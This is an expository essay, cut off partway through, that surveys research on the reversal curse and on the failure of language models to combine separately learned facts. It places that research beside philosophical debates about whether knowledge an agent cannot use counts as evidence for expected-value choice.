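# The reversal curse and uncombined facts in language models: does knowledge a model fails to integrate count as its evidence?

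## Facts learned in training and the evidence for a choice

The reversal curse is a failure of generalisation in large language models. A model that learns a fact in the form "A is B" often cannot answer a question that gives B and asks for A. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the failure in *The Reversal Curse*, after they trained models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" and found that the models could not say who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. In a related failure, a model can learn two facts from separate texts, reproduce each on request, and still not draw the conclusion that follows from both. In either case the model has unintegrated knowledge, meaning stored facts that it fails to use in a question or choice where they are relevant.

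On a common view in ethics, an agent should choose the option with the highest expected value relative to its evidence. It is unclear how this view applies to an agent that has learned a relevant fact but cannot use it when choosing.

### How a language model learns and uses a fact

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Each run is called a forward pass, so an answer of a hundred tokens takes a hundred forward passes.

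Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how a forward pass turns input text into output. The largest version of GPT-3, one of the models that Berglund and colleagues used, has 175 billion weights. In pretraining, the first and longest phase, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, check what probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and adjust the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Fine-tuning later applies much the same procedure to a smaller body of text. Developers use it to adapt a model to a task, and researchers use it to teach a model new facts in wording and order that they control.

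After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, and it keeps no copy of the training text. A fact remains only as the change it made to the weights. A stored fact is one that the model can reproduce in at least one context, usually one that resembles the text in which it learned the fact. This kind of training also includes no step that checks a new fact against old ones or works out its consequences. Berglund and colleagues point out that training teaches a model to predict what people would write, and that a model might have inferred a conclusion without producing it when prompted.

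The prompt is the text that a user or developer supplies at the time of use. A fact in the prompt is present as tokens in every forward pass, and attention lets the model draw on any earlier token at each point in the text. Suppose the prompt contains "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", followed by a question about who directed that film. The model can match the title in the question to the title in the sentence and pick out the name beside it. The order of the name and title in the sentence makes little difference, because both are in the prompt.

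A fact in the weights exists as a disposition to produce certain continuations after certain cues, not as two halves stored side by side, so a question draws on the fact only if it supplies a suitable cue. Berglund and colleagues sketch how a single training step might produce a one-way disposition, and leave a full explanation to later work. A step on "A is B" may alter the model's representation of A so that it carries information about B. But the error that drives the step is in predicting B after A, and reducing it doesn't require the model to predict A after B. A printed telephone directory is similarly one-sided. It takes a reader quickly from a name to a number but is nearly useless for going from a number to a name. However, a patient reader could go through the whole directory line by line, and a model has no comparable way of going through its weights.

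*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested how much it matters whether a model gets facts from training or from its prompt. The experiments mainly used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. In one, the researchers either fine-tuned the model on a set of statements about fictional celebrities or put the whole set in the prompt. They then asked questions that reversed the order of the original statements and checked whether the model rated the right name as more likely than three wrong ones. It was right nearly every time with the facts in the prompt, but almost never after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing because it always preferred names that had filled the answer position during training.

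The gap between fine-tuning and prompting is not always that wide. Lampinen and colleagues also built a dataset around a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, replacing the real words with nonsense ones so that pretraining could not help. Fine-tuning alone gave some success on reversed statements in this dataset, though putting the training text in the prompt still worked better. They suggest that neighbouring facts helped, because a model trained on "birds include eagles" and on the fact that eagles have wings has another way to arrive at "eagles are a type of bird". When the training text contained only one fact about a category, the larger category it belonged to, the model drew further conclusions poorly with either fine-tuning or prompting.

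A model can also bring a stored fact into the text by writing it down before answering. This intermediate text is called thinking, or chain of thought. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model may first write that Swift was born in 1989. Every later forward pass then runs on text that includes that sentence, and the model only needs to recall the 1989 laureate, Camilo José Cela. If the instructions call for an immediate answer, the model has to combine the two stored facts without writing either down. Evans calls success at this out-of-context reasoning. It is often unclear whether a model has combined the facts or memorised the answer, so he picks a question that few texts are likely to contain. Models frequently fail on questions like this even when they have both facts.

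A model may find the same fact easy or hard to use, depending on whether the fact is in the prompt or was learned in training, and on whether the model can reason before answering. The usual statements of how an agent should choose don't explicitly include either factor.

### What is in fact best and what is best on the evidence

Consequentialist theories hold that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences, or on those of something related, such as a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry traces the classic version to Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. In that version, the right act is the one that actually produces the most good. The entry tests this with the case of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus crashes in a freak accident and the teenager dies. If only actual consequences matter, Alice acted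 wrongly. Some utilitarians accept that and call it blameless wrongdoing. Others conclude that rightness must depend on the consequences the agent could have expected.

The second group needs a measure of expected value. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, gives the standard definition, although he goes on to criticise the theory that uses it. Take an act *a* with possible outcomes O₁ to Oₙ. Each outcome has a value V and a probability given that the agent performs *a*. The expected utility of *a* is then

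EU(*a*) = V(O₁) × Pr(O₁ | *a*) + … + V(Oₙ) × Pr(Oₙ | *a*).

An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with likelier outcomes counting for more, so it need not be a value that anybody expects. In the version at issue, the probabilities are those that the agent's evidence supports, and the agent should choose an option with the highest expected utility.

A case from the philosopher Frank Jackson (1991), quoted in full in Kiesewetter's *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent* (2011), shows how far this can diverge from choosing what is in fact best. Jill, a physician, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Almost everyone thinks that she should prescribe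 A, even though she can see that A is certainly not the best of the three.

Feldman assigns values to the outcomes in a variant of the case. A complete cure is worth +100, death −100, the imperfect but safe drug +75, and prescribing nothing −50. In Jackson's lettering, drugs B and C each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, so the safe drug, A, has the highest expected utility. Kiesewetter notes that the simpler rule that one ought to do whatever is most likely to turn out best does not favour A. Drug A has no chance of turning out best, and B and C each have an even chance.

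Objectivists hold that what one ought to do depends on the facts, whether or not one has access to them. They reply that Jill would be to blame if she gambled with B or C, but that blame is a separate question from what she ought to do. Kiesewetter thinks that this leaves her without guidance. She cannot tell which drug she ought to give in the objectivist's sense, but she can tell that it is not A, so if she intends to do what she ought, she must rule out the only responsible choice. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, also rejects objectivism, but she doubts that Jackson's example alone can refute it, since committed objectivists such as Feldman consider the same structure and still say that the best drug is the right one.

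Feldman objects that expected utility is no easier to apply than actual utility. A real Jill would have to consider some 24,000 licensed drugs, in any dose and combination, and know the value and probability of every possible outcome of each option. This is a serious objection to adopting the rule because it is practical. The objection is weaker if the rule is a standard for judging choices and agents need not do the calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same distinction for consequentialism in general, comparing it to the way physical laws govern a golf ball's flight even though golfers do not calculate forces before they swing. But anyone who defends the rule this way can no longer recommend it for being easy to follow.

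### Which information counts

Suppose drug B is the cure. If that fact is part of Jill's evidence, B has an expected utility of 100 and she should prescribe it. Otherwise, B has an expected utility of 0 and she should prescribe A. With Feldman's values, she should switch from A to B once her evidence makes it more than 87.5 per cent probable that B is the cure. Telling Jill to maximise expected value relative to her evidence therefore doesn't tell her what to do unless it is also clear which information is her evidence.

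An agent has a piece of information as evidence when it is related to that information in a way that means its beliefs and choices should take it into account. If every fact counted as evidence, the rule to act on one's evidence would become the objectivist rule to do what is actually best. The opposite extreme is to count only what the agent actually believes, which is how Mason reads Jackson. Jackson required that a guide to action must "in some appropriate sense be present to the agent's mind", and an agent's actual beliefs naturally seem to meet that condition. Kiesewetter objects that an agent could then escape an obligation simply by not believing an inconvenient truth for which she has overwhelming evidence.

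Most of the interesting proposals lie in between. Kiesewetter takes a person's available evidence to be the facts she would take into account if she used her rational capacities appropriately, though he says his argument does not depend on this. Mason prefers to ask what a reasonable agent, who reasons well enough but not exceptionally, would believe in the circumstances. She thinks full rationality is too demanding a standard for real agents, and points out that the same choice between actual and idealised arises for the agent's probabilities and values.

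These proposals handle ordinary ignorance fairly well. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bob feeds his children a rotten hamburger because he was not paying attention and missed the rot. The bad result was foreseeable, though he did not foresee it. His son Don does not know that rotten meat makes people ill, so when he serves it to his sister, the result is not foreseeable to him. An agent that has learned the relevant fact but cannot retrieve it from the question at hand differs from both, because it has not overlooked something in front of it and does not lack the information.

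### The Corlite case

In an invented example, a model learns during training the sentence "Corlite is the powder kept in the blue drums at Site 7" and, from a separate document, "Corlite reacts violently with water". Later, a user reports a small fire beside the powder in the blue drums at Site 7 and asks for an immediate answer on whether to use water or foam. The user does not name the powder, and the model has no time to think before answering. Foam is safe beside any powder on the site, while water is slightly better if the powder is harmless and disastrous if it is Corlite.

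In version one, the model learned the first fact in one direction, from the name "Corlite" to the blue drums at Site 7. It mentions the drums when asked what Corlite is, and it describes the violent reaction when asked how Corlite behaves with water. But the user's message starts from the drums, and the model cannot recall the name from them, so it does not use the warning about water.

In version two, the training text stated the first fact the other way round, as "The powder kept in the blue drums at Site 7 is Corlite". The model can now name Corlite when someone asks what is in the drums, and it can state the danger when someone asks about Corlite and water. But it does not combine the two facts when it answers a question about a fire immediately, so it says "water", as it did in version one.

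Whether that answer was a mistake by the standard of expected value depends on what the model's evidence includes. If it includes both stored facts, then given that evidence the powder beside the fire almost certainly reacts violently with water, and foam has a much higher expected value. If it includes only the user's message and whatever the model can reach from it, the powder is one unnamed powder among many, and water may have the higher expected value if few of those react with water. We can ask this without deciding whether a language model is an agent in the full sense, because its answer selects between options with better and worse consequences.

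The comparison with Jill does not settle whether the model has evidence against water. Kiesewetter imagines a third person who knows that drug C is the cure and can tell her so. Until that person speaks, the information lies entirely outside Jill, and few would call it her evidence. The model, by contrast, learned the facts about Corlite in training. They remain in its weights, and a differently worded question would bring out either one. But when the model chooses, they influence its answer no more than if it had never learned them.

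## The reversal curse: experiments, causes and repairs

In version one of the Corlite case, the model can get from the name to the drums but not from the drums to the name. Researchers have reproduced this kind of failure in many models since 2023. They can partly explain it, and they have several training methods that reduce it.

### What counts as the reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues define the reversal curse by the probability a model gives to the right answer. Suppose researchers train a model on sentences that put a name before a description, then prompt it with one of the descriptions. The model suffers from the reversal curse if it gives the right name no higher a probability than a random name.

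A model can answer wrongly without meeting this definition. Training might raise the probability of the right name from one in a million to one in a hundred. The model would still nearly always answer wrongly, but the fact would have had some effect in the reverse direction.

"A is B" stands here for any relation that has an inverse. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, point out that swapping the two ends of a sentence does not always give a valid reverse. The reverse of "Alice's child is Bob" is "Bob's parent is Alice", which uses a different relation word. "A whale is a mammal" has no reverse of this kind, because most mammals are not whales. Berglund and colleagues avoided the problem by using descriptions that each fitted one invented person, so every reverse question had a single right answer.

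The curse applies only to facts that a model learned in training, not to facts in its prompt. Berglund and colleagues also put each statement in the prompt, along with three worked examples, and asked GPT-3 to reverse it. All four sizes of the model they tried, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, reversed at least 96 per cent of the facts, and most reversed all of them.

### The experiments of 2023

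Berglund and colleagues ran three experiments. For Experiment 1, they had GPT-4 generate names and descriptions of invented celebrities, and split these facts at random into three sets of 30. One set always put the name first and another the description first. The third gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, to give the model a chance to learn that such facts can be reversed. Each fact had 30 paraphrases per order, which made 3,600 short documents in total.

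After fine-tuning GPT-3 on these documents, the researchers asked about the one-order facts in ten new wordings each. They counted only exact matches. The largest version, GPT-3-175B, gave these results:

| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 per cent is partly an effect of the scoring, since a name is easier to reproduce exactly than a description.

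The researchers also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the right name and to a random wrong one when prompted with a description. They did this for three fine-tuning runs of each of the four sizes of GPT-3. None of the twelve comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and in eleven of them the right name was on average slightly less probable than the wrong one. Fine-tuning had not made the right name measurably more likely than a random one, so the models were not narrowly missing the answer.

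The researchers tried many learning rates and batch sizes, repeated the experiment with Llama-7B, and enlarged the training set to 40,000 documents. They also tried prompt tuning, which trains only extra input vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged. None of these changes raised performance in the reverse direction above chance.

Experiment 2 tested GPT-4 on real people. The researchers asked it for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it named the right parent 79 per cent of the time. For the pairs it got right, they then gave it the parent and asked for the child. It succeeded on 33 per cent of these, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. The comparison on these pairs is therefore 100 per cent against 33, not 79 against 33. For example, GPT-4 could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

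Berglund and colleagues treat this result as tentative because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on. GPT-4's later training might also have made it avoid discussing private individuals. To check this, Berglund and colleagues ran the questions on Llama-1 models that had only been pretrained, which were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

Experiment 3 replaced facts with instructions. Some Llama-1 models were trained on text of the form "Answer <question> with <answer>", and others on "Answer with <answer> when you see <question>". The researchers then asked the questions. Accuracy was above 80 per cent when the question had come before the answer in the instruction, and below 7 per cent when it had come after. They attributed the lower accuracy to chance. This is closer to a failure of choice than the results of the other two experiments, because the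 second group had been trained on instructions for a situation and mostly did not follow them when it arose.

These experiments are limited because fine-tuning on a few thousand synthetic sentences differs from pretraining on trillions of tokens, and Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that the curse might not appear in some setting they did not test. But two other groups reached similar conclusions at about the same time using quite different methods, so the result is less likely to be an accident of the set-up.

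Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models from scratch instead of fine-tuning existing ones. The training text was biographies of 100,000 invented people, each beginning with the person's name (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024, *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*). The models failed completely when asked to name a person from biographical details.

Roger Grosse and colleagues studied pretrained models of up to 52 billion weights with influence functions, which estimate how much a given training example affects a given output. Berglund and colleagues report that, in this study, examples with A before B had far more influence on the step from A to B than examples with B before A. When a model translated from English into Mandarin, training texts with the English first also mattered much more than texts with the Mandarin first. The method relies on a chain of approximations,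 and the models are private, but the study doesn't share the weaknesses of the fine-tuning experiments.

People find backward recall harder as well, though Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark.

### Newer models and everyday facts

Later tests on left-to-right models give similar results. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned three of them on facts in one order and tested both orders. Two tasks concerned parents and children, and another used T-REx, a collection of facts that each link an entity to a description. The table gives the share of exact answers.

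| Model | Trained parent to child, tested in reverse | Trained child to parent, tested in reverse | T-REx, same order | T-REx, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 6.9% | 87.3% | 2.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.5% | 1.4% | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 3.0% | 1.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen-3.5, the newest of the three models, is designed for reasoning but did no better than the others. However, the test cut off answers at 32 tokens, which left no room for thinking, so it cannot show whether thinking would have helped. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found the same failure in Gemma-3 4B, a Google model from 2025. Ordinary fine-tuning left its reverse accuracy close to zero, even though a large share of the other facts in the training text appeared in both orders.

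All these newer models are small by current standards, and none of the experiments fine-tuned a leading commercial model of 2026 on one-way facts. Size alone is unlikely to fix the reversal curse, since Berglund and colleagues found no improvement between 350 million and 175 billion weights, but a large model may differ from a small one in other ways.

People who use large models seldom notice the reversal curse, because pretraining text is so large and varied that well-known facts appear in both orders. It shows up with facts that are rare or nearly always written in one order. Golovneva and colleagues give an example from the American national anthem. In March 2024, GPT-4 correctly gave "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave" as the line after "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there". When they gave it the second line and asked for the one before, it answered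 incorrectly.

### Why a training step works in one direction

In the sketch that Berglund and colleagues gave, a step on "A is B" rewards the model for predicting B from A and never for predicting A from B. Jeon and colleagues work this out exactly for a simplified model with one attention layer. They summarise what the model has stored in a table Y, with an entry for each pair of tokens. The entry Y(B, A) measures how strongly the presence of A in the input supports B as the next token. To make a prediction, the model adds up the entries for the tokens in its input, with more weight on those that get more attention, and converts the totals into probabilities. If p(B) is the probability of B before the step, a step on "A is B" has three effects:

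- It raises Y(B, A) in proportion to 1 − p(B).
- It lowers Y(C, A), for every other token C, in proportion to p(C).
- It leaves every entry of the form Y(C, B) exactly as it was, including Y(A, B), the one that the reverse question needs.

Suppose there are four tokens and every entry starts at zero, so each token has a 25 per cent chance of coming next. Suppose also that one step on the sequence "A B" changes the entries by the full amounts above. Y(B, A) rises to 0.75, and the other three entries for A fall to −0.25. The probability of B after A is now e^0.75 / (e^0.75 + 3e^−0.25), or about 48 per cent, while the probability of A after B is still 25 per cent. Enough repetitions of the step bring the forward probability as close to 100 per cent as one likes, but the reverse probability never changes. Jeon and colleagues prove this for any number of tokens, as an analogue of an earlier theorem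 by Hanlin Zhu and colleagues (2024).

If the text continues after B, B does become part of the input, and training changes the entries for B. But those changes favour whatever came next in that text, which is usually not A.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* by asking which weights training eventually settles on. Their model also has one layer, and it learns pairs (A, B), such as husbands and wives, through a single matrix. One block of the matrix maps each A to its B, and another maps each B to its A. Many matrices would fit the forward facts perfectly, and some of them would also give correct answers to the reverse questions.

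Ma and colleagues build on an earlier theorem about gradient descent. It tends towards the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that give every right answer a clear lead over the wrong ones. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it is small for matrices with a simple structure. Ma and colleagues show that after training on forward facts alone, the block from B to A is zero. The model then gives every candidate name the same score on a reverse question, so the right name is no likelier than any other, as Berglund and colleagues had measured in GPT-3.

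A matrix for a single pair shows why an unused entry stays at zero. Let the rows be outputs A and B, and the columns inputs A and B. Training on the forward fact requires a 1 in row B, column A. Let the reverse entry, in row A, column B, be *y*, and the other entries be zero. The matrix has rows (0, *y*) and (1, 0), and its nuclear norm is 1 + |*y*|, which is smallest when *y* is 0. Storing the reverse fact would increase the norm without improving the fit to the training data. The theorem also includes relation words and competition between names, which this example omits.

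The theorem relies on strong assumptions. Attention is fixed so that the model always gives equal weight to the name and the relation word, and the vector for "wife" is exactly the negative of the vector for "husband". A large model, by contrast, has many layers, learns where to attend, and represents most names with several tokens. Ma and colleagues mention other proposed explanations, including one by Boshi Wang and Huan Sun, who suspect that inconsistent and entangled representations of the same concept cause the curse. The one-layer results show that left-to-right training is enough to produce the curse, but not that it is the only cause in a large model.

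### Repairs that reorder the training text

If a model is never trained to predict A from B, the obvious remedy is to add text that trains it to. Writing out every fact in both orders would work, but it would take a lot of labour and give the model unnatural text. Golovneva and colleagues avoid the labour by reversing the training text mechanically. Their method, reverse training, uses every training string twice, once as written and once with its parts in reverse order. The model still reads and predicts from left to right, but when a string has A before B, the reversed copy puts B first, so B is in the input when the model has to predict A.

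The effect of training on reversed text depends on the size of the units being reversed. Golovneva and colleagues tried reversing every token, reversing every word, reversing the words but keeping names intact, and reversing the order of randomly cut segments. They compared the methods on a task with made-up code names, where the training text gave every fact forwards and half of them backwards as well, and the test covered the other half. Ordinary training scored zero. Reversing every word scored 95.8 per cent when names were two words long but only 2.0 per cent when they were five words long, presumably because the model then learned the names backwards. Keeping names intact scored 100 per cent at every length.

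They also used reverse training to fine-tune a 7-billion-weight Llama-2 model on the kind of invented facts that Berglund and colleagues used. When the training text put names before descriptions, ordinary fine-tuning scored zero on reverse questions. Reversing the words but keeping names intact scored 89.7 per cent, and reversing the order of random segments scored 99.0 per cent. When descriptions came first, keeping names intact raised the reverse score only from 4 to 6 per cent, because the model had to produce a whole description and the method had reversed the description's words. Reversing the order of random segments could keep a description in one piece, and it scored 70 per cent.

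Reversal also helped in pretraining, though less. Golovneva and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in both directions, and compared it with a model trained on two trillion tokens in the normal direction. Given ten attempts to name the celebrity child of a given parent, the ordinary model succeeded 3.9 per cent of the time and the best reverse-trained model 10.4 per cent. General ability changed little. Across nine standard tests, the model trained with random segments reversed averaged 48.8 per cent, against 49.4 per cent for the ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation and 47.5 per cent for one that saw the same trillion tokens once.

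In the experiments on invented biographies, reverse training let a model recall a person's name from their details, but only when the question was asked in certain ways. A model trained on reversed text with names intact gave the right full name 99.0 per cent of the time when the question listed all six details from a biography, and 0.0 per cent of the time when it gave only the birth date. The name comes after all the details in the reversed biography, so the model seems to learn it as something that follows from all of them together. When asked for the surname alone, given all six details, the same model was right 0.3 per cent of the time. It could produce the surname only after producing the first name.

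### Repairs that change what the model predicts

Other repairs leave the text in its original order and change the training task. The model fills in blanks using the text on both sides, instead of always predicting the next token. If A is blanked out of "A is B", the model has to predict A from "is B".

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, tested this with GLM, a family of models that can train on either next-token prediction or filling in blanks. They used invented names and descriptions, with the name always first. After next-token training, GLM-2B and GLM-10B both scored zero on reverse questions. After training on blanks, they scored 88 and 74 per cent. The model, the facts and the order of the text were the same in both conditions, so the training task must account for the difference.

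They then adapted the method for Llama, which normally attends only to earlier tokens. During part of fine-tuning, the researchers hid 15 per cent of the tokens, and Llama had to recover them using the tokens on both sides. The rest of fine-tuning was ordinary next-token training, and the model generated its answers from left to right as usual. Reverse accuracy rose from zero to 68 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model and 72 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter one, and forward accuracy did not fall.

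The same method helped much less on other tasks. When the training text put descriptions first and the question gave the name, Llama gave the right description a higher probability but hardly ever produced it exactly. On school mathematics problems reversed so that the model had to find a missing quantity from the answer, accuracy rose only from 5.3 to 6.5 per cent. Solving those problems requires reasoning backwards through several steps, and recovering a hidden token gives little practice at that.

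Coda-Forno and colleagues compared two ways of training on blanks. One used BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions. The other fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on each passage preceded by a copy with blanks, so the model could train from left to right and still use B to predict A. On the invented celebrities, reverse accuracy was 86.4 per cent for BERT and 45.0 per cent for Gemma. On comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", it was 60.2 per cent for BERT and 16.7 per cent for Gemma.

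They then tested the method otherwise unchanged but without ever hiding A, the item that the reverse question asks for. Reverse accuracy fell to 0 per cent for both models on every dataset where they could run this test. Seeing the text in both directions is therefore not enough, and the model must also have to produce A at some point in training. For BERT-style training even that did not work reliably, and on the simplest dataset the model succeeded consistently only if the training sometimes hid A and sometimes hid B. This may help explain Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier finding, as described by Golovneva and colleagues, that BERT-like models did not escape the curse.

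Masked diffusion models learn to fill in blanks from the start of training. They generate text by starting with every position blank and filling the blanks in over several rounds, in any order. Jeon and colleagues trained two of them, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on the same one-way facts as the three left-to-right models. After training on parent-to-child facts, LLaDA answered 48.3 per cent of the reverse questions and Dream 50.0 per cent. On T-REx, LLaDA scored 81.5 per cent in reverse and Dream 35.0 per cent. Both models scored well above the left-to-right models in reverse, but well below their own scores in the trained order. Dream's developers built it from a left-to-right model, and Jeon and colleagues suggest that it may have kept some of that model's one-sidedness.

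Jeon and colleagues point out that training on blanks may not cure the curse, even though the model practises predicting A from B. The blank comes before B in the training example ("[blank] is Knowledge") but after B in the reverse question ("Knowledge is [blank]"). A model could learn to fill the blank in one position and fail to fill it in the other.

Their explanation again uses the table Y. Training a model to fill in a blank where A belongs, with B in the context, raises Y(A, B), the entry that left-to-right training never changes. Most current models represent position only by adjusting how much attention each token gets. In a one-layer model of this kind, Y(A, B) is therefore the same wherever the two tokens appear, and position affects only how heavily the model weights it.

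They tested this by training one-layer models that differed only in how they handled position. On reverse questions with short sequences, the model that mixed position into the stored entries scored 11.5 per cent. The model using RoPE, the standard method in large models, scored 43.1 per cent, and the one using ALiBi, which only adds a distance penalty to the attention scores, scored 99.8 per cent. A left-to-right model of similar size scored zero. The ordering fits their account, but they warn against treating it as a general recommendation, because a method that helps with reversal may do worse on tasks that depend on exact position, word order or very long texts.

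### The identity bridge

Ma and colleagues propose a repair that keeps next-token training and adds sentences that carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", without ever stating the reverse facts. They call these sentences the identity bridge, after an earlier proposal for questions that require two facts.

The identity sentences are empty, yet they help in Ma and colleagues' one-layer model because training favors a matrix with a small nuclear norm. They force the entries from A to A and from B to B to be positive. For a single pair, the matrix then has rows (1, *y*) and (1, 1), where *y* is the reverse entry. The nuclear norm is √5, or about 2.24, when *y* is 0, and 2 when *y* is 1. Filling in the reverse entry lowers the norm, so training fills it in. Ma and colleagues prove that the full one-layer model then answers every reverse question correctly.

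The researchers tested the idea on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 100 invented married couples. Training on the forward facts alone gave a reverse accuracy of zero, and adding the identity bridge raised it to about 50 per cent. The fix is less general than this result suggests, because the plain version, "The name of Alice is Alice", did not work at all. The researchers had to rephrase it as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeat each forward fact, with the best results at six repetitions.

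The model also learned a shortcut. The rephrased sentence has the same name in the question and the answer, so the model began to give Bob as the name of Bob's wife. Within a few steps of training it did this nearly every time. The rate fell to about 10 per cent in the first 200 steps, then slowly rose again. Accuracy also fell with longer names, from close to 100 per cent when each "name" was a number that formed a single token to about 10 per cent for names of three tokens. Success also depended on weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. The best value gave 55 per cent, and a value half as large gave 12 per cent.

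The bridge may also teach part of the reverse. "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" uses the reverse relation, refers to Bob as Alice's husband, and has Alice as its answer. A model that has learned who Alice's husband is needs only a small step to identify Bob's wife. This fits the finding of Coda-Forno and colleagues that a model must at some point be made to produce A. But the sentence never puts Bob's name next to Alice's, so the model has to make part of the connection itself. Of the repairs, this one comes closest to having a model work out the reverse from what it has already learned.

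### Two entries for one fact

A person who learns that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* seems to learn a single fact, which can answer questions about either the composer or the work. If a repaired model worked the same way, the repair would have turned a one-way fact into knowledge that the model can use in both directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for such a single fact inside the models they had trained to fill in blanks, and did not find one.

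They recorded the models' internal activity at the point where the answer was due, for a forward question and for the reverse question about the same fact. They measured how similar the two patterns were, averaged over 20 facts. If both questions drew on one stored fact, the patterns should be closer to each other than to the patterns for unrelated facts. The forward and reverse patterns were far apart in both kinds of model.

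Two patterns can be far apart and still be connected in a regular way, for example if the same shift always leads from a forward fact to its reverse. To test for this, the researchers subtracted the reverse pattern from the forward one for each fact, and did the same for pairs of different facts. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of difference apart. For the model trained from left to right with a blanked copy, the classifier could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. For the BERT-style model, it could not distinguish them from two facts about the same subject.

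Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the repaired models store the forward and reverse directions as separate entries, each accessed in its own way. The evidence is suggestive, but they acknowledge that a linear classifier cannot rule out a more complicated connection between the two patterns, and they studied models of modest size. They also do not expect the two patterns to be identical, since "A composed B" and "B is by A" differ in emphasis. Still, the simple theory supports their conclusion, because the forward and reverse directions are different cells in the table Y, and training on blanks fills in each cell separately.

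This affects how we should describe the Corlite model in version one. It has an entry that leads from "Corlite" to the blue drums, because it learned the fact in that order. If the theory is right, it has no entry, even a weak one, that leads from the drums to the name. Training on the reverse order would add that entry rather than give access to one that was already there. Whether the model could recognise "Corlite" in a list of possible powders is a separate question. But when the user mentions only the drums, nothing that these experiments have identified in the weights would make "Corlite" more likely than the name of any other powder.

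## Facts that are learned separately and not combined

In version two of the Corlite case, the model has both facts in the direction needed to answer the user's question, but it does not combine them.

### Chaining facts and inferring patterns

Evans counts as out-of-context reasoning any non-trivial reasoning that does not appear in the text the model is working on, whether it happens inside a forward pass or during training. It has two main forms.

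One way to combine facts is to chain them. To answer the two-hop question "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", a model needs the facts that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his spouse. Lennon is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but is not mentioned in the question. The answer follows by deduction from the two facts.

In the other form, the model infers a pattern from many training documents, none of which contains it. A model that trains on hundreds of separate records of one coin's tosses might learn that the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time. No single record implies this, and all of them together make it only probable.

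Reversal involves only one fact. The training sentence about *Abyssal Melodies* contains everything needed to answer who composed it, whereas a two-hop question requires combining two sentences. Some questions require both reversal and combination. In version one of the Corlite case, the model would have to go from the drums to the name, against the order in which it learned the fact, and then from the name to the reaction. An experiment on chaining therefore has to present both facts in the order that the question follows, or the reversal curse alone could cause a failure.

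### Two-hop questions about invented facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 triplets to rule out memorised answers. Each triplet contains a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

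For 450 of the triplets, the training data included the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered once directly and once step by step. These questions gave the models practice at combining facts. For the other 243, the training data included only the single facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. With 30 paraphrases of every item, the training set came to 68,580 question-answer pairs. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on this set.

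All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the unseen two-hop questions when they could think before answering. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Throughout training, Llama and Qwen gave the right city about the same probability as a city taken from another test question. Berglund and colleagues had found the same with reverse questions.

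When Llama answered immediately, its accuracy was at chance whether or not the researchers had trained it on the practice examples. Removing the step-by-step examples did make it less accurate when it thought before answering.

Balesni and colleagues then tried two ways of making the facts easier to combine. One was to control which layers stored each fact. A forward pass goes through a model's layers in a fixed order, so the model has to retrieve the first fact in an earlier layer than the second. If training scattered facts over the layers at random, about half the pairs would be in the right order and accuracy should be near 50 per cent, so scattered storage could not explain a complete failure. The researchers still tested the idea by training the first fact of each pair into layers 0 to 12 of Llama and the second into layers 12 to 24, but immediate accuracy did not improve.

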